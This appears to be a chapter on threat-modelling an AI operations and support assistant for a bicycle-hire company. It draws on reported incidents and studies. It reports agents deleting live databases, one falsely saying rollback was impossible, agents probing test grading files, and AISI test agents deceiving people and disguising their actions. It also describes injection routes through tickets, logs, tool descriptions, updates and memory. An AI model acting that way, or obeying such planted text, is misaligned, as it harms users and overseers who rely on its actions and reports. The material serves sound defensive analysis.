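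Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to catch such cases. They list everyone the assistant affects, including people who never use it, and ask what each of them values. The opposite of each value is a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a disclosure is a loss, and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so a late message is another. The team then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss. Doshi and colleagues wrote the resulting rules into a formal model and used a program to search for counterexamples within a limited number of steps. The program found a privacy leak without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the checks into a running assistant.

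### Replit, Kiro and later deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent had deleted the live database of a project he was building on Replit, a service that writes software from chat instructions. He had told the agent to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically.

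The incident belongs mainly to the fourth path. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the underlying software still accepted the deletion. The false statement about the rollback could have done as much damage as the deletion if he had believed it and rebuilt the data by hand.

People still dispute why AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending, failed in one region in mainland China in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper wrote that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database.

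Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the event. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had not seen evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. The reported reply includes no figures that would let an outsider check this last claim.

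Both accounts could be true. The permissions would explain why a deletion was possible, and the agent's output would explain why one was requested. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. If Kiro did delete the environment, somebody either approved the deletion or had changed that setting, and Amazon didn't specify which in its statement. A company that records only "user error" would correct the engineer's permissions without asking why deletion looked like a suitable repair, while one that records only "AI error" would leave the permissions in place for the next tool. Amazon's own remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, applies whichever account is right.

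Accounts from the second half of 2026 rest on weaker evidence. In July a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal web project in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The agent ran a program that empties the database it works on and is meant to be given a disposable copy, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. All 22 tables lost their contents, and backups restored only part of the data. If the developer's account is accurate, this is a clear case of the third path. Nobody asked for a deletion, and a filter that searched the agent's command for the word "delete" might have missed it.

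In September another developer alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim, but the developer has since removed the post, so the claim is weak evidence. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to save much.

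We can't estimate from these incidents how often mistakes happen, because people publish dramatic losses and nobody counts the uneventful changes or the small errors that staff quietly correct.

### How often the assistant gets it wrong

Gao and colleagues tested 18 agents, each a different combination of a model and the program that runs it. Each agent attempted 12 infrastructure tasks three times, each time in a fresh environment. The agents had full administrator rights, and nobody intervened. Software then inspected the state each agent left behind, without relying on the agent's own report.

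The best combination, Anthropic's Fable 5 with Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Across all combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, for example through a restart, and only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks, so it may not apply elsewhere, but the hire company could easily miss this kind of error. If the assistant restarts the unlock service but leaves the incident marked as open, the bicycles work again while staff keep looking for a fault.

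InfraBench also includes an audit of the agents' commands, which flagged 27 of 16,511 as risky. In 22 of these, agents probed the test's own grading files. Three others destroyed files, and two switched off protections. Those last five are about 0.03% of all recorded commands, which might suggest that dangerous commands are extremely rare.

Gao and colleagues warn against this. Their records do not show that anyone reviewed every unflagged command, so a command without a flag may have gone unexamined. Logs exist for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and a language model did the reviewing. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged database before saving its recovery log. This can erase the data that the repair needs, even though opening a database looks like reading it. Only three commands in the audit are flagged for destroying files, so most of these cases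 cannot have that flag.

These tasks are harder than changing a price, and customer-service benchmarks are closer to the hire company's work. In τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, a model talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and calls tools. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. The benchmark repeats each task and reports both the model's average success rate and how often it succeeds in every trial. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and in the retail tasks it succeeded in all eight trials less than 25% of the time. That model is far out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about an assistant bought today. Repeating the trials is still useful, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

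Suppose an assistant succeeds in 90% of trials, with each request tried eight times. If every request has the same 90% chance and trials are independent, a request succeeds in all eight trials only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of eight). If nine kinds of request always succeed and a tenth always fails, 90% of requests succeed in all eight. Fable 5's results on InfraBench are closer to the second pattern, since six of its eight imperfect attempts came from two tasks that it never completed. When an assistant fails this way, retrying does not help, but a company can find the kind of request that fails and stop sending it to the assistant.

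The hire company has not yet measured an error rate, so it starts by assuming that the assistant makes 99.5% of its 500 weekly changes correctly. At that rate, 2.5 changes a week are wrong, or 130 a year. If errors are independent, only about 8% of weeks pass without one, but a short pilot of 50 changes would still have a 78% chance of showing no errors. The company also has to measure errors per request, because about 3% of requests that need six changes would contain at least one wrong change.

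Whether 130 is a lot depends partly on what the 12 staff would do without the assistant, since people make mistakes in operations too. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that classic studies identify operator actions and software faults as prominent sources of outages. In a 2003 study, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson found that operator error was the largest single cause of failures at two of the three internet services they examined. These studies predate chat assistants, so they support putting the operator on the list but do not show whether an assistant would raise or lower the number of errors.

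More recent research doesn't settle that either. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems that use language models and found that only two could make changes. Neither included a controlled comparison of outcomes in production, so the hire company would have to count its own errors. If staff got four of 500 manual changes wrong, 2.5 errors would be fewer, but one wrong change by the assistant might affect all 40 stations, where a person's mistake would have affected one.

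### Whether to list the model as an adversary

An adversary is a threat source that intends the harm or profits from it. NCC Group advises treating the model as a potential threat actor, which comes close to classing it as an adversary. The alternative is to list the model with mistakes and faults. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 produced new evidence for both views.

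AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

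The agent's behaviour looked like an adversary's in important ways. It deceived people without being told to, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. AISI had set up some runs badly, which made the task seem impossible within its rules. But as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports, agents went beyond their instructions even in some runs they could have completed as intended.

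However, AISI explains the actions as attempts to complete the assigned task. It had deliberately opened internet access and disabled the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It cannot yet say to what extent the agents treated the situation as fictional. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent observations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, writes that AISI itself accidentally attacked other companies, which puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test. The exercise also differs greatly from a refund desk because its task was to break into something.

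A model's behaviour depends on the conditions around it, so a fixed label is less informative. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 210 workplace tasks under 16 sets of conditions, varying the supervisor's messages, the messages from other agents and the notes in the assistant's memory. The models disclosed restricted information in 16.5% of cases when none of the three pushed towards unsafe conduct, 60.1% when two did and 50.3% when all three did. Some of these messages directly asked for disclosure or for action before approval, so part of the rise is obedience to a bad request. The operator's tone is therefore part of the hire company's threat model, because an operator who types "just do it, we'll get approval later" may make several kinds of error more likely.

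The choice of label matters most when the team decides what a control must withstand. Suppose the company caps each refund at £30 and a customer is owed £90. If the model's errors are random, it will sometimes request £90 and the cap will stop it. But a model that keeps trying until the task is complete may request £30 three times, and every call will be valid. The team therefore has to look for ways around each control, as it would with an attacker, even though the model gains nothing from the refund. The team also has to store the change history where the assistant has no write access.

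Calling the model an adversary implies intent, which the evidence doesn't support. Nobody at the hire company could confidently fill in NIST's ratings of intent and targeting for a language model. The team can avoid guessing by listing the model as a separate threat source. They can still set permissions for the worst case, as Narasimha does for injection, and estimate how often the model goes wrong from the company's own count of errors.

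## People who misuse the chat itself

Some people who use a chat assistant want something they are not entitled to. They fit the definition of an adversary much better than a language model does, and they need no special equipment. The hire company's 60,000 customers can type anything they like into its web chat, and a message that starts a fraud can be as short and polite as any other.

The company's team sorts people who misuse the chat into four profiles. The table describes the company before it adds any controls, when the web chat asks visitors for a name and a hire number but does not require a login.

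| Who | Aim | Access | Effort | Likely gain from one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunter | A refund or discount she is not owed | Web chat, in her own name | A few minutes of typing | £4 for an average hire, up to £120 for an annual pass |
| Impostor | Control of another customer's account | Web chat, in the customer's name | Minutes, once he has her name and a hire number | A £450 bicycle at her expense, and a record of where she rides |
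| Employee exceeding her role | Money, information about someone, or a shortcut | Staff channel, with her own login | One message | Up to £120 per refund, or one person's travel history |
| Outsider with a stolen staff session | Money, data or disruption | Staff channel, as the employee | Days of preparation, or the price of buying a session | Whatever all eight tools can reach |

A person who misuses the chat can gain much less than the company loses. A vandal who uses a stolen session to delete the bookings earns nothing and costs the company £10,800.

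### Customers who talk the price down

A customer can legitimately ask for a discount, and the company may be glad to give her one, but inventing a reason for it is misuse. The team therefore has to write down what customers are allowed to receive before it can measure how much they have obtained through misuse.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in 2025 when its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat program Slack. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model announced that it would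 stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

A second report titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) covers a later phase with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as manager. The shopkeeper needed the manager's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. The hire company would have the same problem if it used a second copy of its assistant to approve refunds. It should also count refunds, credits and discounts together, because a customer who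 fails to get one can ask for another.

These results are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would succeed. Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing the shop and risked nothing, and the company had added no special defences. Anthropic says customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the fall in discounts. The models are also more than a year old. However, Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The hire company's equivalent is to check the payment records before each refund, which works however well a customer argues.

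Suppose 30 customers a month each get one refund they are not owed. The company loses £120 a month if they claim for average hires and £3,600 if they claim for annual passes. By the time the monthly accounts check reveals the losses, a false story that gets refunds may have spread to other customers.

### Impostors and the Instagram takeovers

An impostor asks for something the real account holder is entitled to. In spring 2026, impostors did this on a large scale against Instagram. Its owner, Meta, had an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their accounts, and users could ask it to email a password reset link.

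Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account. It sent the password reset link even when the address was different. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. An intruder could then potentially read the owner's direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and see any linked accounts.

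The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected, and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta counted users who had their password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It told Nebraska that its count of 37 users in that state was an upper bound, because some of the people who entered the accounts may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek reports the same reservation about the total, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* also describes 20,225 as Meta's upper bound. But this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) gives the number as "at least" 20,225, which turns the upper bound into a lower bound.

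The count includes only account takeovers. It leaves out cases where an attacker reset a password but two-factor authentication blocked the login. Those resets were also wrong changes, so the system may have made more wrong changes than were counted.

The attack took very little effort. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which an attacker gives the assistant a username and asks it to link a new email address. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that the system also considered the user's apparent location, which attackers could fake.

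The rewards varied with the attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that somebody defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. Attackers also took short account names, which collectors buy, and claimed they were worth more than half a million dollars in total. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says two names alone were reportedly worth over $1 million combined. Nobody has confirmed these prices, but they show why a team should estimate an impostor's gain from the most valuable account he could take, since an average account may be worth almost nothing to him. Victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human to get their accounts back.

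Early reports by Engadget and The Decoder said that the attack worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta's letter contradicts this, and according to Krebs on Security, the attackers also said that their method failed on such accounts. Attackers usually have an interest in exaggerating their success, so their agreement with Meta makes Meta's version more credible.

The start date is less certain. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. By Meta's dates, the abuse lasted 44 days and affected an average of about 460 accounts a day. Krebs on Security reports that instructions began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the problem. This publicity may have alerted Meta, although Meta does not say in its letter how it found out.

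### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

People disagree about what kind of failure this was. The newsletter *this week in security* wrote that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. The Decoder called the case a prompt injection at its core and cited a security blog that described it as a confused deputy. Meta told the attorneys general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection and blames the decision to let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step.

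A team that accepts the press's account will conclude that the weakness is in the model. It will list the threat that someone may persuade the assistant to change an address, and it will test only with persuasive messages. The danger is that the company then buys a model that refuses more readily, sees it refuse the test messages, and assumes the problem is solved.

Under Meta's version, the weakness is in the software that sends the link, so the team will look for every route to that software, including web forms and phone menus, and check whether each one verifies the address. This search can find faults that no conversation with the assistant would reveal. But a team that treats the problem as an ordinary bug may forget to ask what changed when it connected an assistant. Meta does not say in its letter whether the public could reach the faulty code before the tool existed.

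Meta's explanation of the mechanism is better. The request in the video contained no hidden instruction or elaborate story, and nothing suggests that the model had to break a rule to act on it. But the phrase "functioned as intended", from a letter by the company's own lawyer, is too generous, because to an Instagram user the model, the application and the recovery software are one service, and that service gave away accounts.

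Both versions lead to the same control, which is to check facts outside the conversation, such as which address is on file or who holds the owner's phone. A locked-out owner and a thief can send the assistant exactly the same message, so no model could tell them apart from the text alone. Meta says that when the tool relaunches, the system will verify the address against the account before any reset begins. The Decoder, which blamed the model, recommends mandatory confirmation through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified.

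This can shut out real owners, because people who use account recovery have often lost the thing that would prove who they are. If the system accepts only the old email address, an owner who has lost access to it stays locked out. A company has to decide whether it would rather lock out some owners or let in some impostors. The hire company can be strict, since a customer who cannot prove her identity loses at most an annual pass worth £120, and staff can sort that out by hand. Instagram users who are locked out may lose years of messages and photographs.

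Attackers have long talked human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the chatbots to such employees. An assistant can handle thousands of conversations at once and usually handles each one separately, so it may miss a series of similar requests that might make a support worker suspicious by the tenth.

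Ordinary testing might not have caught the fault. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that Meta said it was rigorously testing its AI systems when it launched the assistant in March. A tester who used her own account and email address would have seen a quick and helpful recovery. She would have had to try someone else's account to see the problem.

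Fixing one route may also leave others open. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported further hijackings a day after Meta declared the issue resolved, and The Decoder mentioned a possible second method through Facebook's recovery process. Meta says it is reviewing similar recovery processes on all its platforms. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that Meta also plans to extend the recovery help, which began in the United States and Canada, to more countries.

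### Identity checks that fail

An identity check outside the conversation can be faulty. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented several such cases at the security conference DEF CON in 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) say in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the research earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends in bug bounties, which are payments companies make to people who report flaws in their systems.

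In some cases the assistant let the attacker act as another customer. Two pieces of software read the same message differently, so the service checked the attacker's own identity and then gave him the victim's data. In another case the researchers took over an account through an automated phone line, whose security question had an answer short enough to guess. The chat and the phone line gave access to the same account but verified users differently, so the account was only as safe as the weaker check. A company that secures its chat should therefore compare the chat's identity checks with those of its phone line and email desk.

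In another example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, an attacker wrote a message that looked as if it contained an earlier approval from the support team. The assistant treated the approval as genuine, and the example ends in a refund of $4,200. They do not make clear whether a real company paid this money or whether it was a demonstration. Either way, a customer can fake an approval that exists only as text in the conversation, so the hire company's assistant would have to find the approval in a record that customers cannot edit.

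The security firm Pen Test Partners found a related flaw in the rail company Eurostar's chatbot. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that an attacker could alter earlier messages in a chat session to get around the chatbot's restrictions. The harm was small because the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data. Pen Test Partners warned that such flaws would matter more if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or accounts. A company that adds a tool to an existing chatbot should reassess any flaws it had dismissed as harmless.

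Intigriti sells bug bounty services, so it benefits from alarming examples. Its write-up also doesn't count the assistants on which the attacks failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The bounties are still meaningful evidence that the flaws were real, because companies don't normally pay for reports they don't believe.

### Staff who share one credential

Employees start with more access than customers, and an assistant can give them more without anyone deciding to. Suppose the hire company's 12 operations staff have different rights when they log in to each system directly. Six support staff can search bookings, read tickets, issue refunds and change contact details. Three people who manage prices can search bookings, read tickets and set prices. Three engineers can read tickets, restart services, query the database and edit runbooks.

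In the staff channel, all 12 people talk to the same assistant, and it calls tools with its own credential, not theirs. Each person therefore gains the rights of all the others. If we count one permission per person per tool, the staff have 45 permissions through their own logins (24 for support, nine for pricing and 12 for engineering). Through the assistant they have 96, because 12 people can each use eight tools, and nobody approved the extra 51. The number of people who can change every price has risen from three to 12, and so has the number who can delete the bookings.

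Sharing a credential can also let one person bypass rules that require two. In the payment system's own screens, one support worker enters a refund of more than £50 and a second releases it. The assistant's account is allowed to do both, so one employee can have the assistant refund £120 to a friend without a colleague seeing it.

It is then hard to find out who was responsible, because the payment system records only that the assistant made the refund. To identify the employee who asked for it, an investigator needs a chat log that links each tool call to an employee, and the application may not keep one. An employee could also use "run SQL" to edit the change history.

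Some employees misuse the chat for reasons other than money. One might look up where a former partner rides each morning. The search takes seconds and changes nothing in the database, but it could put that person in danger. Other employees exceed their role to be helpful. A support worker might restart the payment service because a customer is waiting, and she may not know that the overnight card run has started. Tighter permissions would stop both kinds of employee, but the threat of being caught does little to deter someone who believes she is doing her job.

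Less public evidence exists for this risk than for the Instagram takeovers. In *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann (2026) mentions a report by The Information that an in-house AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people. He does not say whether a shared credential was the cause or whether anyone misused the data. The argument about shared rights rests mainly on how credentials work, and a company can test it in a few minutes by having an employee ask the assistant for something outside her role.

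### Outsiders in a staff session

When an employee logs in, her browser usually receives a token that keeps her logged in for hours or days. A thief who copies this token can often use the service as if he were her. Two-factor authentication may not stop him, because she has already completed that step. The Instagram attackers, by contrast, still had to log in.

Stealing a staff session takes more work than posing as someone else in the web chat. The thief has to infect an employee's laptop, for instance, or buy a token from someone who has. But because the assistant uses a shared credential, a thief can reach the database through any of the 12 staff sessions, including that of a temporary worker who only answers tickets. If the assistant respected each person's own rights, only three of those sessions would give access to it.

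The assistant also saves an intruder time. He would normally have to work out which systems an unfamiliar company has and how to operate them. Instead, he can ask the assistant in plain English, and it may explain the tools and then use them for him.

### The hire company's two entrances

Support staff and web chat visitors use the same four tools through the same credentials, so the sharing problem extends to customers. "Search bookings" returns up to 50 bookings per call because support staff need to look through other people's hires. Customers don't need to, but the booking system can't distinguish their requests from those of staff.

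"Change contact email" could let an impostor repeat the Instagram takeovers on a smaller scale. According to the inventory, one wrong change costs £450 and the customer takes 10 days to notice. If a thief takes over three accounts a day, he has 30 by the time the first victim complains. Those would cost £13,500, more than the £10,800 for deleted bookings. The company would probably have to refund the customers.

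For the web chat, the team therefore adds three entries to its threat list:

- A customer invents a reason for a refund.
- An impostor changes the email address on someone else's account.
- A visitor reads other customers' bookings.

The application could address most of the second and third entries by checking a login and taking the customer number from it instead of from the conversation. The login would not help with the first entry, because the bargain hunter is who she claims to be, so that entry still needs the payment check.

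The company knows which employee is logged in to the staff channel but doesn't use that information when the assistant runs a tool. The team adds one entry to the threat model for an employee who uses a colleague's permissions and another for an outsider who takes over an employee's session. If the assistant applied each employee's own permissions, the first threat would largely disappear, and the outsider could do only what the victim is allowed to do.

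An employee could still misuse rights she properly holds. Any of the six support staff could ask the assistant to refund a friend's £4 hire, and it would carry out the request, which would look normal. Staff could do the same on the payment screen before the company had an assistant, so the team records only what the assistant adds, mainly speed. At ten seconds a request, one employee could issue 90 refunds in 15 minutes.

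## Attackers who write what the assistant reads

An attacker doesn't need to use the chat if he can leave text where the assistant will read it. Suppose a support worker at the hire company types "summarise this morning's tickets" in the staff channel. One ticket comes from somebody who has never hired a bicycle, and part of it contains instructions he wrote for the assistant. If the model follows them, it can use all eight tools in the session, although the support worker asked only for a summary.

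Attacking an assistant through text it reads is called indirect prompt injection. Employees use the assistant largely to deal with text from outsiders, so it reads a lot of untrusted material in staff sessions, where it has its most powerful tools. Restricting login to employees is therefore a weak reason to consider the staff channel safer.

### Where outsiders can write

Tickets and emails are the easiest place for an attacker to start, because anyone who knows the support address can create a ticket. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "external content attacker", who has no access to the system and only supplies material that the agent will read. In one of the paper's demonstrations, text in a web page made the agent produce the attacker's output instead of doing what its user had asked, and the user did not have to click on anything.

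In the hire company's web chat, text in a ticket could get the assistant to issue a refund or change a contact email. In the staff channel, it could get the assistant to use any of the eight tools. Even "read ticket" is useful to an attacker, because text that gets the assistant to open 40 other tickets would switch off the overdue alarm on each of them.

Bookings have the same weakness, since customers can write notes in them. "Search bookings" returns up to 50 at a time, so one customer's note can end up in a conversation about someone else's hire.

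Anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on one, can write text that a browsing assistant may read. The hire company's assistant has no tool that opens web pages, so the team leaves this source out of the threat model for now. If somebody later lets the assistant check a weather site before it sets prices, it will read the site's text in a session where it can also call "set price".

Staff wikis and incident histories are harder to reach, but outsiders' text gets into them when employees copy from tickets. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes two attacks on such collections, drawn from the survey by Bilal and colleagues. In one, false documents push the assistant towards a wrong diagnosis. In the other, the attacker floods the collection with documents that make the model refuse to continue. The assistant then stops helping in the middle of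 an incident, which does harm even if it has no write tools.

### False monitoring data

A log line often repeats something a visitor sent, such as the web address he asked for or the username in a failed login. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system produces about itself, as a channel that an adversary can write to. Logs still look trustworthy because the company's own software writes them.

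*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests how far an outsider could get this way. Its attack program, AIOpsDoom, starts with no information about its target and uses only the public interface. It maps the site's pages and forms, then sends requests that are bound to fail, such as one that names a user who does not exist. It puts text where the software will copy it into an error log. That text gives a false but plausible cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would weaken the system. The flood of errors sets off an alarm that starts the operations agent, which reads the logs to find out what went wrong.

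The researchers attacked three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. They used two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The repairs were to install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. The attack succeeded least often on the hotel site (82%), mainly because an outsider could write only to its records of web addresses, and their encoding garbled the text. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

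They also tried ten ordinary injections that openly told the agent to do something else. All failed, even in the set-up easiest for the attacker, and in about half the trials the agent identified the text as malicious. The false diagnosis worked much better because it let the agent carry on with its task and offered a quick way to finish it. It also got past three existing injection detectors. Sometimes the agent added correct details about the installed software that the attacker had not supplied, which would make the bad repair more convincing to an engineer asked to approve it.

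The 90% figure does not apply to an assistant bought today. Both models are old, and GPT-4.1 already resisted slightly better than GPT-4o. The agents could also run general commands, and most of the trials used no special defences. But whether an attacker can write to the logs depends on the logging software, so a newer model does not prevent it.

The hire company's "restart service" tool provides such a route. After a restart, it returns the last 100 lines of the service's log so that the engineer can see whether the service came back. Anyone who can open the company's website can write into those lines without an account or a ticket. In the same session, the assistant can also use "run SQL", whose worst single error costs £10,800.

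### Tool descriptions and updates

The application puts the tool list into the model's context, so the model reads whatever a tool's author writes in its description. Many companies install tools that other people wrote and let them update automatically. A hostile supplier can put instructions in the description, or leave the description unchanged and alter what the code does, which doesn't require influencing the model.

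Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, treat descriptions as untrusted for this reason. They took eight harmless tools and made a malicious version of each, with the same description and visible function. Their checker performed best when it used the descriptions, the tools' requests to the operating system and the effects of a mock run, classifying 88% of the 16 tools correctly. If it either admitted or refused each tool, its published scores imply that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and blocked no harmless ones. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate a general rate, but two malicious tools passed even though the check included a mock run.

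Many suppliers are careless without being hostile. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent tools.

A trustworthy supplier can also pass on somebody else's attack. In July 2025, according to Amazon's security bulletin, an attacker used an access token with too broad a scope to add code to the public repository of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editors. Amazon then shipped that code in an official update. 404 Media reported that the added code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems changed. It withdrew the version and released a clean one.

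The programmers who installed that update had done nothing unusual. It came from the real supplier through the normal channel, so checking the publisher's identity would not have caught it. Amazon's token, like PocketOS's, could do more than its job required, and Amazon's customers were exposed to the result but could not inspect the token. Amazon said that a programming mistake by the attacker prevented the damage.

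The hire company's refund tool is a connector from its payment provider, and the connector updates automatically overnight. The provider, or anyone who breaks into its release process, can therefore write into every session.

### Text that the assistant keeps

Text in a ticket normally affects the assistant only until the conversation ends, but text stored in its long-term memory can affect later conversations too. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions. They demonstrated the attack but didn't measure how often it works.

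In the hire company's staff channel, the assistant can use "edit runbook" to change the notes it reads. On Tuesday, a ticket could therefore lead it to save a false rule about refunds. On Friday, a customer who has never seen the ticket might ask for a refund in the web chat, and the assistant would apply the rule. Anyone investigating the Friday conversation would find nothing suspicious in what the customer typed.

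Published tests of injection defences may not cover attacks through the agent's memory or tool descriptions. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume for their comparison that both are trustworthy, and say that earlier work does the same. A good score in such a test is therefore not evidence that a product can withstand poisoned notes or a compromised supplier.

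### Drawing the paths

The team can find its exposure by drawing every path from a source that outsiders can write to, through the model, to a tool that changes something.

1. List everything that can enter the model's context: the standing instructions, tool descriptions, conversation, tool results and stored notes. Use a log of what the model really receives, because a diagram may be out of date.
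2. For each item, write down who can put words there, including through another system.
3. For each kind of session, list the tools that can change operational state, going by their effective permissions.
4. Draw an arrow from each source that outsiders can write to, to each of those tools in the same session.
5. Look for tools that can write to something the assistant reads later. Draw an arrow back to that source, then repeat the fourth step for every session that reads it.

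The second step is the easiest to get wrong by guessing, but the team can test it. To prepare their own defence, Pasquini and colleagues send a harmless, unique marker word through every public entrance and then search the telemetry for it. The hire company can type such a word into a ticket, a booking note and a failed login, and then search the model's logged input. A match proves that a path exists, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the team may have missed an entrance.

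The table shows the result for the hire company, where a path is a combination of one source, one entrance and one tool. Seven tools can change something in a staff session, counting "read ticket" but not "search bookings", and three can in the web chat.

| Source | Who can write there | Sessions that read it | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Anyone with the support address | Web chat and staff | 10 |
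| Booking notes | Any customer | Web chat and staff | 10 |
| Service logs | Anyone who can open the website | Staff | 7 |
| Refund tool's description | The payment provider, or an intruder in its release process | Web chat and staff | 10 |
| The assistant's notes | Staff, and any of the people above through "edit runbook" | Web chat and staff | 10 |

That makes 47 paths, too many to treat one by one, but many share a step. If the assistant could not edit its own notes, outsiders would lose all ten paths in the last row.

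It helps to write beside each arrow what the text's author could do without the assistant. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a ticket has no right to query the database, so the arrow from tickets to "run SQL" breaks the rule badly. The arrow from a customer's booking note to a refund on her own hire is less worrying, because she could have asked for that refund herself.

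None of this is visible from the credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions somebody has authorised. When the assistant follows an instruction from a ticket, the payment system receives the request from the usual account, and the chat log records a real employee who was logged in at the time.

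### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the drawing into a quick test. It names three properties of an agent:

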